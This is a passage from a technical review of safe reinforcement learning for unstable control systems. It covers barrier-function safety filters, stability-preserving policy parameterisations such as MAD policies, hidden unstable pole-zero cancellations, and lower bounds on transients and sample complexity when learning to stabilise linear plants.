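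Vignola and colleagues tested the method with 30 sampled models on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a cart-pole. The learner stayed within the budget in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both tasks. The main experiments drew the outcome of each step separately instead of sampling whole models, a shortcut that the proof does not cover. In a comparison of three ways of sampling, one of the other two caused small violations on the cart-pole.

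Vignola and colleagues also ran a neural-network version on a race car for 75 episodes, with three repetitions. This version replaces the Gaussian process with five networks trained on the same data, and they state that it does not inherit the guarantee. The budget limited the energy lost in collisions, so light contact with the tyres was acceptable. The car improved on its first policy and stayed within the budget. It lost more energy in collisions when only the average prediction was checked.

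Even with a perfect safety check, a learner may never find the best policy. The theorem guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those the learner can reach from a safe first policy through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose a car's first policy passes an obstacle on the left, but the better route is on the right. If every policy in between hits the obstacle, a learner that changes its policy gradually and safely never finds the better route. A human can help by supplying a first policy for each side.

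### Filtering the proposed action

A safety filter leaves the policy alone and corrects its actions. The designer describes the safe set by a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if, at every state, some permitted input satisfies

dh/dt > −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The filter applies the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h). If α(h) = h, for example, h can shrink no faster than e⁻ᵗ and so never becomes negative.

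For the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, with a safety limit of x ≤ 10 and h = 10 − x, the condition becomes u ≤ 10 − 2x. At x = 2, the filter allows any input up to 6. At x = 9, the input must be −8 or lower, so the filter changes a proposed 0 to −8 and leaves a proposed −9 unchanged.

The actuators must be strong enough for this, so the safety limit must not lie beyond the plant's point of no return.

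When the dynamics are unknown, the filter can use a Gaussian process and require the lowest plausible value of dh/dt to satisfy the condition. But if the model is too uncertain, no input passes. Most methods then rely on a backup policy. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) proposes exploring instead. The learner applies the input with the highest plausible value of dh/dt, measures the result, updates the model and checks the filter again. If the true value is as high as hoped, the plant stays away from the boundary. If not, the measurement lowers the estimate for that input, and the learner tries another.

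Suppose the plant is dx/dt = x + bu, inputs must stay between −12 and 12, and the learner does not know whether b is 1 or −1. At x = 9, safety requires an input of −8 or lower if b is 1, and 8 or higher if b is −1, so no input is safe in both cases. The learner tries −12. If b is −1, the state rises at 21 per second, but after a hundred-thousandth of a second it has moved only 0.0002. Measuring the state then reveals the sign of b, and an input of 12 brings the state down.

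Capone and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the filter regains a valid input before the plant reaches the boundary. The designer must know a valid barrier function h and limits on the plant's speed and smoothness. At every state, some input must also satisfy the condition with a margin. The method does not certify each exploratory input, so the guarantee depends on sampling fast enough. If h is 1 and can fall by up to 100 per second, and the learner may need 1,000 samples, each sample must take less than 10 microseconds.

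The main simulations sampled every 10 microseconds, or 100,000 times a second. A car with cruise control needed exploratory inputs for about the first 6 seconds and a quadrotor for about the first 2, and both stayed safe. The car's learner started with no model of the dynamics, only ten data points for tuning the kernel. At lower sampling rates, some runs left the safe set, though fewer than with random exploratory inputs. The main sampling rate is 2,500 times the X-29's 40 commands a second, so these results do not show that the method would work on such an aircraft.

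### The cost of checking everything

Grid-based certificates scale badly. With 100 grid points per variable, a plant with two state variables needs 10,000 checks and one with six needs a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a grid that is fine only where necessary. They also note that the computation need not run in real time, because the last certified policy can control the plant for as long as necessary. The method of Yang and colleagues has a worst-case running time that grows with the cube of the number of state–input pairs. With two state variables and one input, halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many pairs and multiplies the worst-case time by at least 512.

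Sampling whole models avoids the grid, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a random model has a 1% chance of being close enough to the real plant in one state variable, about 300 samples give a 95% chance that at least one is close. With four state variables, the same calculation gives about 300 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't apply to so few. Policies that are stable by construction need no such checks, although they restrict what the learner can try.

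Gaussian processes also require computation that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The learner keeps running totals for each grid cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells, so the time per update stays constant however long the run.

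In one study, a simulated rover explored a 40 × 40 map of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees (a gradient of about 0.55) were unsafe. The algorithm assumed that the gradient changes by at most 0.08 from one cell to the next. If the data show that a cell's gradient is at most 0.40, its direct neighbours are at most 0.48 and therefore safe. A cell two steps away could reach 0.56, so the rover has to take a measurement closer to it first. The rover also enters a cell only if it can get back out through certified cells.

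The exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing time, and the rover entered no unsafe cells. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe cell, but it needed fewer measurements. The result of each move is known exactly and the rover can stop in any cell, so only the terrain is uncertain. On an unstable plant, the dynamics are uncertain too, and the state keeps changing while the learner computes.

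## The case for searching only among policies that cannot destabilise

Certifying every exploratory step takes computation and reliable error bounds. A fifth group of researchers avoids these checks by restricting the policies the learner can express. They parameterise the policy so that every parameter value, including a random initial one, gives a stable closed loop. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then adjust the parameters, and stability does not depend on the step size, the cost function or the length of training.

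Roberts, Manchester and Tedrake (2011) tried this early, in *Feedback controller parameterizations for reinforcement learning*. They used REINFORCE to train a simulated flexible robot arm to reach a target, and compared four ways of parameterising a linear controller. Some natural choices performed very poorly, while the Youla parameterisation gave better and more robust results.

### Responding to disturbances instead of the state

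The idea is easiest to see on a plant that is stable without control:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

A learner that knows the coefficient 0.9 can calculate the latest disturbance from its measurements:

w(t−1) = x(t) − 0.9x(t−1) − u(t−1)

Suppose the policy responds only to this disturbance, with u(t) = m·w(t−1). The plant then follows

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + m·w(t−1) + w(t)

The parameter m does not multiply the state, so the state decays by a factor of 0.9 per step whatever the value of m. The input depends on the disturbance but does not affect it, so there is no feedback loop to destabilise.

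If the plant starts at zero and no disturbance is larger than 1, the state stays within 1 + 10|0.9 + m|. The best choice is m = −0.9, which cancels what remains of each disturbance one step after it arrives and keeps the state within 1. With m = 5 the bound is 60, and with m = 100 it is 1,010. A bad parameter can therefore push the state past a safety limit, although it cannot cause exponential growth.

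The learner can also change m at every step. If m stays between −5 and 5, the input never exceeds 5 and the state never exceeds 60, however often m changes. Switching freely between feedback gains can destabilise the system, even if each gain is stabilising on its own.

Restricting the policy in this way excludes no stabilising policy, provided the input may depend on all past disturbances. For example, the gain K = −0.5 gives a closed-loop factor of 0.4, and the same inputs come from

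u(t) = −0.5[w(t−1) + 0.4w(t−2) + 0.16w(t−3) + …]

The weights shrink, so bounded disturbances give bounded inputs. The destabilising gain K = 0.2 would make the weights grow by 10% per step, and the parameterisation excludes such weights.

*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) proves the corresponding result for nonlinear plants. The controller runs a copy of the plant model to reconstruct the disturbances and passes them through any stable system, such as a suitably built neural network. The closed loop is then stable even if training stops early.

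### When the model is wrong

Suppose the plant's true coefficient is 0.95, but the learner still uses 0.9. Its estimate of the disturbance now contains part of the state:

x(t) − 0.9x(t−1) − u(t−1) = w(t−1) + 0.05x(t−1)

Multiplying this by m and putting it into the plant equation gives

x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + 0.05m·x(t−1) + w(t) + m·w(t−1)

The input now depends on the state, so there is a feedback loop again. Without disturbances, a solution of the form λᵗ must satisfy

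λ² − 0.95λ − 0.05m = 0

At m = 1, one solution is λ = 1, and this solution exceeds 1 for larger m, so the closed loop is unstable for every m above 1. At m = 2, the state grows by about 4.6% per step. For negative m, the loop stays stable down to m = −20, so it is still stable at −0.9, the best value for the learner's model.

In their work on MAD policies, Furieri and colleagues give a general condition for stability under model error. The gain of the part that responds to disturbances must be less than

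1/[γ_Δ(γ_F + 1)]

Here, γ_Δ limits the size of the model error and γ_F limits how strongly the real plant amplifies its inputs and disturbances. In the example these are 0.05 and 20, so the condition allows any m between about −0.95 and 0.95. If the true coefficient were 0.905, the condition would allow values up to about 17, and the exact upper limit would be 19. A better model lets the learner search a wider range of m, but the designer has to know how wrong the model can be.

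Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, tested a version with limited gain on a simulated, linearised cart-pole whose pole weighed between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. The policy responds to "surprises", the differences between the measurements and a model's predictions. It kept the pole stable over the whole range, with close to optimal performance. A standard recurrent network added to the same base controller became unstable with light poles, although it had looked stable for the length of a training run.

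### Unstable plants need a controller first

Applying the same policy directly to an unstable plant does not work. On the plant

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

any m other than −1.2 leaves part of each disturbance in the state, where it grows by 20% per step. Even the right formula needs an exact model. If the learner estimates the coefficient as 1.19 and uses m = −1.19, the state still grows by 19% per step.

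The usual solution is to stabilise the plant first. With u(t) = −0.3x(t) + v(t), the 1.2 plant becomes

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + v(t) + w(t)

The learner can now choose v(t) = m·w(t−1) freely. But somebody has to supply the gain of −0.3, so on an unstable plant this approach needs the same known controller as methods that improve a stabilising first policy. Unlike those methods, it lets the learner explore with large changes instead of small, careful steps.

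*Stabilizing reinforcement learning control*, by Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues, replaces the hand-written model with one built from recorded inputs and outputs. This reduces the modelling work, but someone must still collect the data without letting the plant diverge.

A controller that stabilises a nonlinear plant from every starting state may be hard to find. The method in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (Furieri, 2026) requires only a model of the plant and a gain that stabilises its linear approximation at the operating point. The policy adds the output of a stable, trainable system to the output of this gain. Every policy of this form keeps the plant stable near the operating point, and every smooth policy that makes the state decay exponentially there can be written in this form.

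This guarantee covers some nearly useless policies. For example, when the policy u = cx³ controls the system dx/dt = −x + u, small errors decay for every positive c, but the region of attraction extends only to 1/√c on either side of zero. That is 0.1 for c = 100 and 0.01 for c = 10,000. A learner with random parameters could therefore start with a policy that is stable by the theorem but makes the state diverge from any realistic starting point. Furieri notes that the theorem does not determine the size of the region, and suggests combining it with methods that certify a larger one.

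Actuator limits also matter, because the trainable input and the stabilising gain share an actuator. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) reserves a set of permitted values for the trainable input and replaces any proposed value outside that set with the nearest permitted one.

### Costs that do not reward stability

A learner restricted to stabilising policies can use a cost function that does not penalise instability. In one test, Barbara and colleagues penalised only control effort, with a large extra penalty above a threshold. Doing nothing would minimise this cost but let the plant diverge. Their learner instead achieved a much lower cost than the base controller while keeping the plant stable.

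Barbara and colleagues ran another test on a plant whose best controller has almost no margin for error, using training runs of 100 simulated seconds. For comparison, they also trained residual policies, which add a network to the base controller but feed it the measurements directly. Some of these were unstable during training, and others performed well for 100 seconds but diverged when the run continued. The policies that responded only to surprises stayed stable in the longer runs and approached the best possible cost.

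Furieri also trained three types of policy, five times each, to move a cart past two obstacles while balancing a pendulum. The residual policy with a feedforward network failed in one run because of instability, and its cost rose sharply in two others. The residual policy with a recurrent network eventually did about as well as the stable design, but had no stability guarantee. All three started from the same LQR gain, so a good base controller alone did not prevent the failures.

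### MAD policies

A policy that reacts only to disturbances can be hard to train. Even the rule u = −0.5x becomes a long weighted sum of past disturbances, and on a nonlinear plant the equivalent rule can be much more complicated. Also, no known type of neural network can approximate every stable system while excluding all unstable ones.

Furieri and colleagues address this by splitting the input into a magnitude and a direction, hence the name MAD:

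u(t) = |M(t) + a(t)|·D(t)

M(t) comes from a stable system driven by the reconstructed disturbances, and a(t) depends on the starting state and fades with time. D(t) is a neural network that maps the state to an output of size at most 1. The network can choose any direction for the input and reduce its size, but cannot make it larger than the magnitude allows. On a stable or pre-stabilised plant, this keeps the closed loop stable.

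If the plant is stable but the learner has no model of it, M(t) is unavailable and the policy becomes u(t) = |a(t)|·D(t). This policy still responds to the state, but the largest input it can apply shrinks towards zero. If a(t) starts at 5 and shrinks by 10% per step, the largest possible input after 50 steps is about 0.03. If a disturbance arrives then, the plant's own stability or the base controller has to handle almost all of it.

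In the test, two simulated vehicles had to pass through a narrow corridor to reach their targets. A simple base controller got them there but did not prevent collisions, so the learner had to improve their routes. Furieri and colleagues trained each policy with DDPG and then swapped the vehicles' starting areas, which required different paths. MAD policies, with or without a model, performed about as well as a standard neural network on both tasks. Policies that responded only to disturbances did much worse after the swap. The MAD policies had about 1,900 parameters and the standard network about 450. Stability did not guarantee that the vehicles would avoid each other, because the cost only penalised collisions.

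### Choosing from a table of gains

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, restrict the learner to a finite table of feedback gains, each of which stabilises the plant. The learner uses DQN, a standard algorithm for choosing among a fixed list of actions, to decide which gains to apply as conditions change, and never sets the motors directly. They aim for a policy class in which every choice keeps the state inside the safe set.

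They trained it in simulation to bring a 1.5-kilogram quadcopter to a hover, with penalties for tracking errors, control effort and changes in gain. They then compared the trained policy with versions that sometimes chose at random and one that always chose at random. Each had 40 runs of 10 seconds, or 1,000 time steps.

| Choice of gains | Average reward | Average number of switches | Largest pitch angle |
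|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
| 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
| 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
| Always random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

No run broke a safety limit. Random choices made the flight less efficient but barely changed the largest pitch angle. This supports the idea that safety came mainly from the table of gains.

The proof gives each gain its own Lyapunov function, so it covers a controller that keeps using one gain, but not one that switches at nearly every step, as the random controller did. *Learning Invariant Stabilizing Controllers for Frequency Regulation under Variable Inertia* (2022) deals with switching in power grids by requiring one Lyapunov function that decreases in every mode. Without such a function, the only evidence that switching is safe on the quadcopter is the simulation, and 40 runs without a failure are consistent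 with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

### A hidden instability

Sznaier and Bozdag (2025), in *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*, show that a search over apparently stabilising controllers can end in an unstable closed loop. Their plant has one variable and must follow a reference r. With a growth factor of 1.2, it is

y(t+1) = 1.2y(t) + u(t)

The reference jumps to some value, stays there for a while and returns to zero. The learner minimises the total squared tracking error, where e = r − y. It considers every controller for which bounded references produce bounded errors. The best one is

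u(t) = u(t−1) + e(t) − 1.2e(t−1)

This controller follows the reference one step late. For a pulse of height 1, it errs only at the start and end, so its total squared error is 2. The best controller that really stabilises the loop has a total squared error of 2.88.

Suppose a disturbance of 0.001 reaches the input once. Two steps later the output is 0.0002, and it then grows by 20% per step, passing 10 at step 62. The controller's output is zero during this growth, because e(t) − 1.2e(t−1) is zero when the error grows by 20% per step.

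Engineers call this an unstable pole-zero cancellation. A pole is the growth factor of one of a system's modes, and a zero is the growth factor of a signal that the system blocks. Here the plant has a pole at 1.2 and the controller has a zero at the same value. They cancel in the formula relating the reference to the error, so the growing mode drops out of the formula but remains in the plant. Changes in the reference never excite this mode, but a disturbance at the plant's input does.

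The flaw therefore does not show up in the tracking cost. Neither adding noise to the reference during training nor penalising the input helps. Sznaier and Bozdag prove that any continuous nonlinear controller with finite memory that achieves the same low tracking error has the same flaw. They confirm this with a small neural network, whose output diverges when they add noise to the input.

Adding noise to the input during training exposes the hidden mode. In one example this produced a properly stable controller, but performance was 25% worse. The noise also has to enter at the right place. On another plant, a controller trained with noise on the input still produced unbounded inputs when the reference changed slightly.

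Stabilising the plant first and then training a second controller gave nearly optimal performance without the hidden instability. This approach works for minimum-phase plants, which have no unstable zeros that the second controller could cancel. It again requires a stabilising controller, but in this simple example the learner could find one by minimising the plant's response to a single impulse.

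The Youla parameterisation excludes the cancellation because it admits only controllers that keep every signal in the loop bounded. Constructing it for an unstable plant requires a model that includes the unstable pole. Sznaier and Bozdag suggest learning such a model as a ratio of two stable systems, with an error measure that shows whether a controller designed for the model will also stabilise the real plant. Calculating that measure currently requires the plant's frequency response, which a short record of inputs and outputs does not provide.

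## Whether a large transient can be avoided in a single run

Four of the five approaches rely on something that a learner on an unfamiliar running plant may not have: a stabilising gain, a simulator or resets, a policy that is safe somewhere, or a plant that is already stable. Only those who would learn to stabilise on the running plant do without all of these, and they accept that the state may grow at first. Chen and Hazan proved that, in the worst case, this growth is unavoidable. For every control algorithm, deterministic or randomised, there is a linear plant on which the regret is at least

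2^(c·L)

where c is a positive constant and L is the size of the system. L is a sum that includes the number of state variables n, the number of inputs multiplied by the number of steps needed to steer the state anywhere, and limits on the matrices and the cost. For the plants in the proof, L is at most about 4n, so the regret is exponential in n. If the algorithm is randomised, the result holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−n/100) for large n.

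These plants have no disturbances, and B is the identity matrix, so the learner can act on every state variable directly. A controller that knew A could apply u = −Ax and bring the state to zero in one step, so the learner's only difficulty is that it does not know A.

### How the state outruns the learner

The proof is easiest to follow for a deterministic learner, which always reacts to the same measurements in the same way. Imagine an opponent who designs A one direction at a time while the learner runs:

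1. The state starts with size 1 along some direction. The learner has not yet seen what A does to that direction, but it has to choose an input.
2. The opponent looks at the input and picks a new direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones. If part of the input lies outside the earlier directions, the new direction follows that part.
3. The opponent lets A map the current direction to twice the new one, with the sign that makes the input add to the growth.
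4. The learner now knows what A does to the old direction, but the largest part of the state has moved to the new one. The cycle repeats until no directions are left.

With three variables, suppose the state starts at (1, 0, 0) and the learner applies the input (0, 0.5, 0). The opponent chooses A to map (1, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0), so the next state is (0, 2.5, 0). If the learner then applies (0, 0, −1), the opponent chooses A to map (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, −2), and the state becomes (0, 0, −6). If the learner's inputs had the opposite signs, the opponent would have reversed its signs too. A deterministic learner would repeat the same inputs on the finished plant, so the opponent could have fixed that plant in advance.

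The state doubles at each of the n − 1 steps before the directions run out, so the bound on the state is 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 512 for 10 variables and 537 million for 30. The state of this plant would also double at every step with zero input, so no deterministic learner keeps the final state of its worst plant smaller than zero input would.

An opponent cannot tailor a plant to a randomised learner in this way, so Chen and Hazan draw the entries of A at random. After t steps, the learner has seen how A acts on its t states and t inputs, which span at most 2t directions. During the first n/8 steps, this is at most a quarter of the n directions in the state space. A maps the unseen part of the state to a new random direction, and the learner must choose its input before it can know that direction. With high probability, the squared size of the unseen part at least doubles at every step, so with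 240 state variables the state reaches a size of at least 23,000 after 30 steps.

The bound for deterministic learners cannot be improved for this type of plant. The method of Talebi and colleagues, which is given B but not A, keeps the state within 2ᵗ after t steps.

The size of the bound depends on the growth per step. The opponent's construction works with any factor above 1. At the X-29's growth rate and 40 samples a second, the factor is 1.16, and the bound for 30 variables is about 74 instead of 537 million. Without noise, faster sampling would lower the bound further, since the learner needs about n samples regardless of the time between them. But on a noisy plant, each sample carries less information when samples are taken closer together.

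### Plants that need many samples

On the plants in Chen and Hazan's proof, which have n state variables, a learner that is given B can work out A after n steps, because it can have observed how A acts on n linearly independent directions. By then, however, the state can have grown to a size of 2ⁿ⁻¹. With a cost of ‖x‖² + ‖u‖², the regret is roughly the square of that, or at least about 260,000 for 10 variables.

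Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, studied plants with the opposite problem, where the state grows slowly or not at all but the learner needs an enormous number of samples. Their simplest example has two variables:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + αx₂(t) + w₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = u(t) + w₂(t)

The input reaches x₁ only through x₂, so the right response to x₁ depends on the sign of α. If α = 0.01, the policy u = −x₁ makes x₁ decay by about 1% per step, while u = x₁ makes it grow by about 1% per step. The learner must learn the sign before it can stabilise the plant. If w₂ is zero and the input and w₁ both have variance 1, an estimate of α from N samples has a standard error of about 1/√N. An α of 0.01 is then two standard errors from zero only after about 40,000 samples, and this number grows without limit as α approaches zero.

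To exclude such extreme cases, Tsiamis and colleagues require every link between variables to have at least a strength μ. The problem then reappears in long chains. Suppose the input acts on the last of n variables, each variable passes a fraction μ of its value to the one before it, and the learner does not know the sign of the final link to x₁. The input reaches x₂ only after n − 1 reductions by μ. To find a stabilising gain with a failure probability of at most δ, the learner needs

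N·σᵤ² ≥ ½·(1/μ)²ⁿ⁻²·((1 − μ)/μ)²·ln(1/(3δ))

where σᵤ² is the limit on the mean square of the input. With μ = 0.5, δ = 5% and σᵤ² = 1, that is about 250,000 samples for 10 variables and 260 billion for 20. The state does not explode in the meantime, because the spectral radius of A is 1. With noise of variance 1, x₁ drifts like the water level in a tank, and its standard deviation after 250,000 steps is about 500.

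The exponent depends on the controllability index, which is the number of steps the inputs take to reach every variable. This index is n for the chain and 1 when B is the identity matrix. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that, for plants whose spectral radius is at most 1, the number of samples is at most exponential in the index, so a polynomial number is enough if the index grows only as log n.

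They prove a separate result about regret, using chains of integrators, in which each variable adds up the values of the next, as position adds up velocity. Small inputs and disturbances accumulate many times over as they move along such a chain. For long runs, the worst-case regret of any learner is at least

2^((κ−1)/2)/(4√n)·√T

where κ is the controllability index. The factor in front of √T is about 40 for a plant with 21 variables and an index of 20, and about 29,000 for one with 41 variables and an index of 40. Unlike the start-up cost in Chen and Hazan's lower bound, it applies for as long as the learner runs.

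This factor remains even when a stabilising gain is known. The proof compares plants that become so similar in long runs that one gain stabilises them all, but the learner still incurs large regret from the experiments needed to tell them apart. Chen and Hazan's upper bound is consistent with this result because its √T term contains a constant that can itself grow exponentially with the number of steps needed to steer the plant.

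### Nearby plants that need different gains

The noise in the hard chain acts only on x₁, so it does nothing to reveal the other links. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether noise on every variable would make stabilisation easy. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that it does not. Their plants are also chains, but x₁ grows by a factor r > 1 without control, and the input may have a small direct effect b on it:

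x₁(t+1) = r·x₁(t) + v·x₂(t) + b·u(t) + w₁(t)

Each later variable receives v times the next one, and the last receives v times the input. They compare a plant with b = 0 to one with a small positive b, and prove that a single gain can stabilise both only if

b < (2v/(r − 1))ⁿ

With r = 1.2, v = 0.05 and 10 variables, the limit is about 0.001. Two plants that differ by 0.002 in a single number therefore need different gains.

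Such a small difference matters because the gains are so large. When b = 0, the input reaches x₁ only through ten links of strength 0.05, so a stabilising policy has to multiply x₁ by more than a million. If the input also acts on x₁ directly, with a strength of only 0.002, that gain feeds x₁ back into itself multiplied by about 2,000.

The learner has to measure b precisely enough to choose between the two plants. If the noise and the input have the same variance and the failure probability is 5%, Zeng and colleagues' bound requires about a million samples for 10 variables, and this number quadruples with each additional variable. Without control, growth of 20% per step over a million steps would multiply the state by a number with about 79,000 digits.

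In a simulation, the learner knew everything except b, which it estimated from random inputs and used to design an LQR gain. The run length needed for a 90% success rate still grew exponentially with the number of variables. These plants are easy to identify to ordinary accuracy, but the accuracy needed for a stabilising gain grows exponentially.

This makes the plants somewhat artificial. Even with a perfect model, a disturbance of 1 in x₁ requires an input of more than a million, which few actuators could supply.

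The bound also assumes that the learner must produce a fixed gain. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) proves that a linear controller with memory can stabilise both plants of the 2023 pair. For two one-variable plants with the same B and different growth factors, a fixed gain can stabilise both only if the factors differ by less than 2, while a controller that also uses the previous state can handle any difference below 4. But if x₁ grows without control and the final link of the chain may be positive or negative, no single linear controller can stabilise both versions, even with memory. The exponential sample requirement may therefore still hold when the learner can use memory.

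### Which approaches the results affect

| Result | What grows exponentially | Do resets help? | Does a known stabilising gain help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hazan | The state and a one-off regret | Yes | Yes |
| Tsiamis and colleagues, on stabilisation | Samples times input energy | Only resets to chosen states | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues (2023) | Samples times input energy | No | Yes |
| Tsiamis and colleagues, on regret | A factor multiplying √T | Not studied | No |

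Chen and Hazan's lower bound applies only when a learner must learn to stabilise the plant while running it. It does not cover a learner that starts with a stabilising gain, a safe policy or a stable plant, or one that can reset a simulator.

The two sample bounds apply more widely, because they also cover a learner that searches noisy recorded data for its first stabilising gain. A learner that starts with a known stabilising gain does not need that search, but the regret bound of Tsiamis and colleagues still applies if it tries to find the best policy.

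Resetting the system keeps the state small but does not reduce the amount of data required. *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (Hafshejani and Faradonbeh, 2026) simulated an unstable chemical reactor with four state variables and counted how often a gain designed from the data failed to stabilise it. The failure rate depended mainly on the total observation time, so ten runs of one second were about as good as one run of ten seconds. The fastest mode grows about sevenfold in one second. In a ten-second run, the state reaches the order of 10¹⁰.

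An ordinary reset to zero does not make similar plants easier to tell apart, either. For the pair studied by Zeng and colleagues, the information a sample gives about b depends on the input and the noise, not on where the run started. For the chain of Tsiamis and colleagues, however, a simulator that can start x₂ at a large value would reveal the sign of the final link almost at once.

### Few unstable modes

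A learner with neither resets nor a stabilising gain can still avoid the worst case if the plant has few unstable modes. Hu and colleagues learn only the unstable modes, which reduces the magnitude of the state from roughly 2ⁿ to roughly 2ᵏ, where n is the number of modes and k is the number of unstable ones. This is consistent with the lower bound because every eigenvalue of the opponent's plant has absolute value 2, so k equals n and the method gains nothing. The value of k is also close to n in large random plants of the kind Chen and Hazan use, where about 39 in 40 modes are unstable.

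These results assume certain conditions on the eigenvalues, and Hu and colleagues' theorem also assumes that there is no noise. Zhang and colleagues, whose version allows noise, point out that the exponential lower bound is a worst-case result, so better guarantees may be possible for particular kinds of plant.

A large transient may be unavoidable even with few unstable modes if the inputs barely affect them. The chain of Zeng and colleagues has only one unstable mode, but with r = 1.2, v = 0.05, b = 0 and 10 variables, an input moves that mode by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the input's size. Hu and colleagues therefore assume that the inputs act on every unstable direction with some minimum strength, and their algorithm takes longer as that minimum falls.

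Hafshejani and Faradonbeh's reactor experiments support leaving stable modes out. When they weakened the effect of the inputs and the noise on one stable mode, the estimates of A and B became much worse, but the resulting gains stabilised the reactor about as often as before.

### A bounded set of candidate plants

Prior limits on the plant can also keep the transient small, at least when there is only one state variable. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, studies plants of the form

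x(t+1) = a·x(t)ᵖ + u(t) + w(t)

with the power taking the sign of x. The learner knows the effect of the input, a limit W on the disturbances, and a closed and bounded set that contains a and p. It waits with zero input until the state exceeds 2W. Then it lists all the plants in the set that fit the measurements, keeps those with the largest exponent, and cancels the midpoint of their predictions.

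If no exponent in the set exceeds 3√3/2 (about 2.6), this rule keeps the state below a single limit for every plant in the set and every starting state in a given range. Above that threshold, no fixed rule works for all plants in any neighbourhood, however small. A linear plant has p = 1, well below the threshold. If a is known to lie between −1.2 and 1.2, disturbances are at most 1, and the state starts between −2 and 2, the state never exceeds 3.4.

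A bounded set guarantees much less when there are many variables. The opponent's plants form a bounded set, since they all have B equal to the identity matrix and an A that at most doubles the size of any state, but the transient can still reach 2ⁿ⁻¹.

The problem can be hard even with a short list of candidate plants. The list in Zeng and colleagues' proof has only two entries. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear System Identification from a Finite Set* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the data needed to identify the right plant from a finite list, without assuming stability. Candidates help if they behave differently enough for a few samples to tell them apart, or similarly enough for one gain to stabilise them all.

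### Whether the inputs must be large as well

Chen and Hazan left open whether a learner could match their algorithm's regret without its exponentially large test inputs. No published result seems to have settled this by late 2026.

The lower bound partly answers this question. If a plant doubles the size of every state, the state can shrink only when the input is larger than the state. Once the state has reached 2ⁿ⁻¹, a deterministic learner therefore needs an input larger than 2ⁿ⁻¹ to bring it back. The open question concerns the earlier inputs, which the learner uses to identify the plant.

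Large test inputs can reduce the number of samples a learner needs. The bounds of Tsiamis et al. and Zeng et al. constrain the product of the number of samples and the input energy, so one input of 1,000 counts as much as a million inputs of 1. In the 10-variable example with b = 0.002, a single input of 10,000 shifts x₁ by about 20, which stands out from noise with a standard deviation of 1. With small inputs, the learner would need about a million samples from a plant whose state grows by 20% per step.

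The benefit can be much smaller when the learner has to estimate all of A and B. In the reactor simulations, the logarithm of the failure rate improved only in proportion to log(1 + σᵤ²), so raising the input variance from 1 to 100 helps as much as observing the plant for 6.7 times as long, and raising it from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the effect. Hafshejani and Faradonbeh explain that a strong input dominates the state it produces, so the learner can no longer separate the effect of the state from that of the input. The relation was fitted to simulations with random inputs that stay constant for short intervals. Chen and Hazan's algorithm instead sends one pulse and then waits, which lets it observe the two effects at different times.

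## How much must be known in advance, and what happens when it is wrong

A bounded set of candidate plants can keep the transient small, but the designer has to know the bounds. Furieri, Guo and colleagues (2021) state in *Near-Optimal Design of Safe Output Feedback Controllers from Noisy Data* that nobody can guarantee safe exploration without some prior information. Suppose a plant is at x = 0.1 and has to stay below 10. For any input the learner chooses, there is a linear plant that would move the state above 10 at the next step, and a learner with no prior information cannot rule that plant out. The disagreement is therefore about how much a designer can realistically know.

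### One gain for a range of plants

Take the plant

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t)

and suppose the designer knows only that a lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and b between 0.5 and 1.5. A gain K is stabilising if a + bK lies between −1 and 1. The candidate with a = 1.3 and b = 0.5 grows fastest and responds least to the input, so it needs a gain below −0.6. The candidate with a = 1.1 and b = 1.5 is the easiest to overcorrect, and it needs a gain above −1.4. Every gain between −1.4 and −0.6 stabilises all the candidates.

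If b can be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8, the gain would have to be both below −1.5 and above about −1.17, so no gain works for every candidate. With these growth factors, a common gain exists only if the largest possible b is less than seven times the smallest. On a faster plant, with a between 1.9 and 2.1, the ratio of largest to smallest b has to be below about 2.6. If the sign of b is unknown, no fixed gain can work, because a gain that slows the growth for a positive b speeds it up for a negative one.

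A common gain also lets the learner explore safely. Furieri and colleagues treat the exploration signal as an extra disturbance and design a policy that is safe against both. In the example, K = −1.2 is the most cautious choice, because a + bK then stays between −0.7 and 0.7 for every candidate. If disturbances are at most 0.1 and the dither is at most η, a state that starts at zero never exceeds

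(0.1 + 1.5η)/(1 − 0.7)

The learner can apply a dither of up to 0.33 from the first step if the safety limit is 2, but no dither is safe with a limit of 0.3, because disturbances alone could push the state to 0.33.

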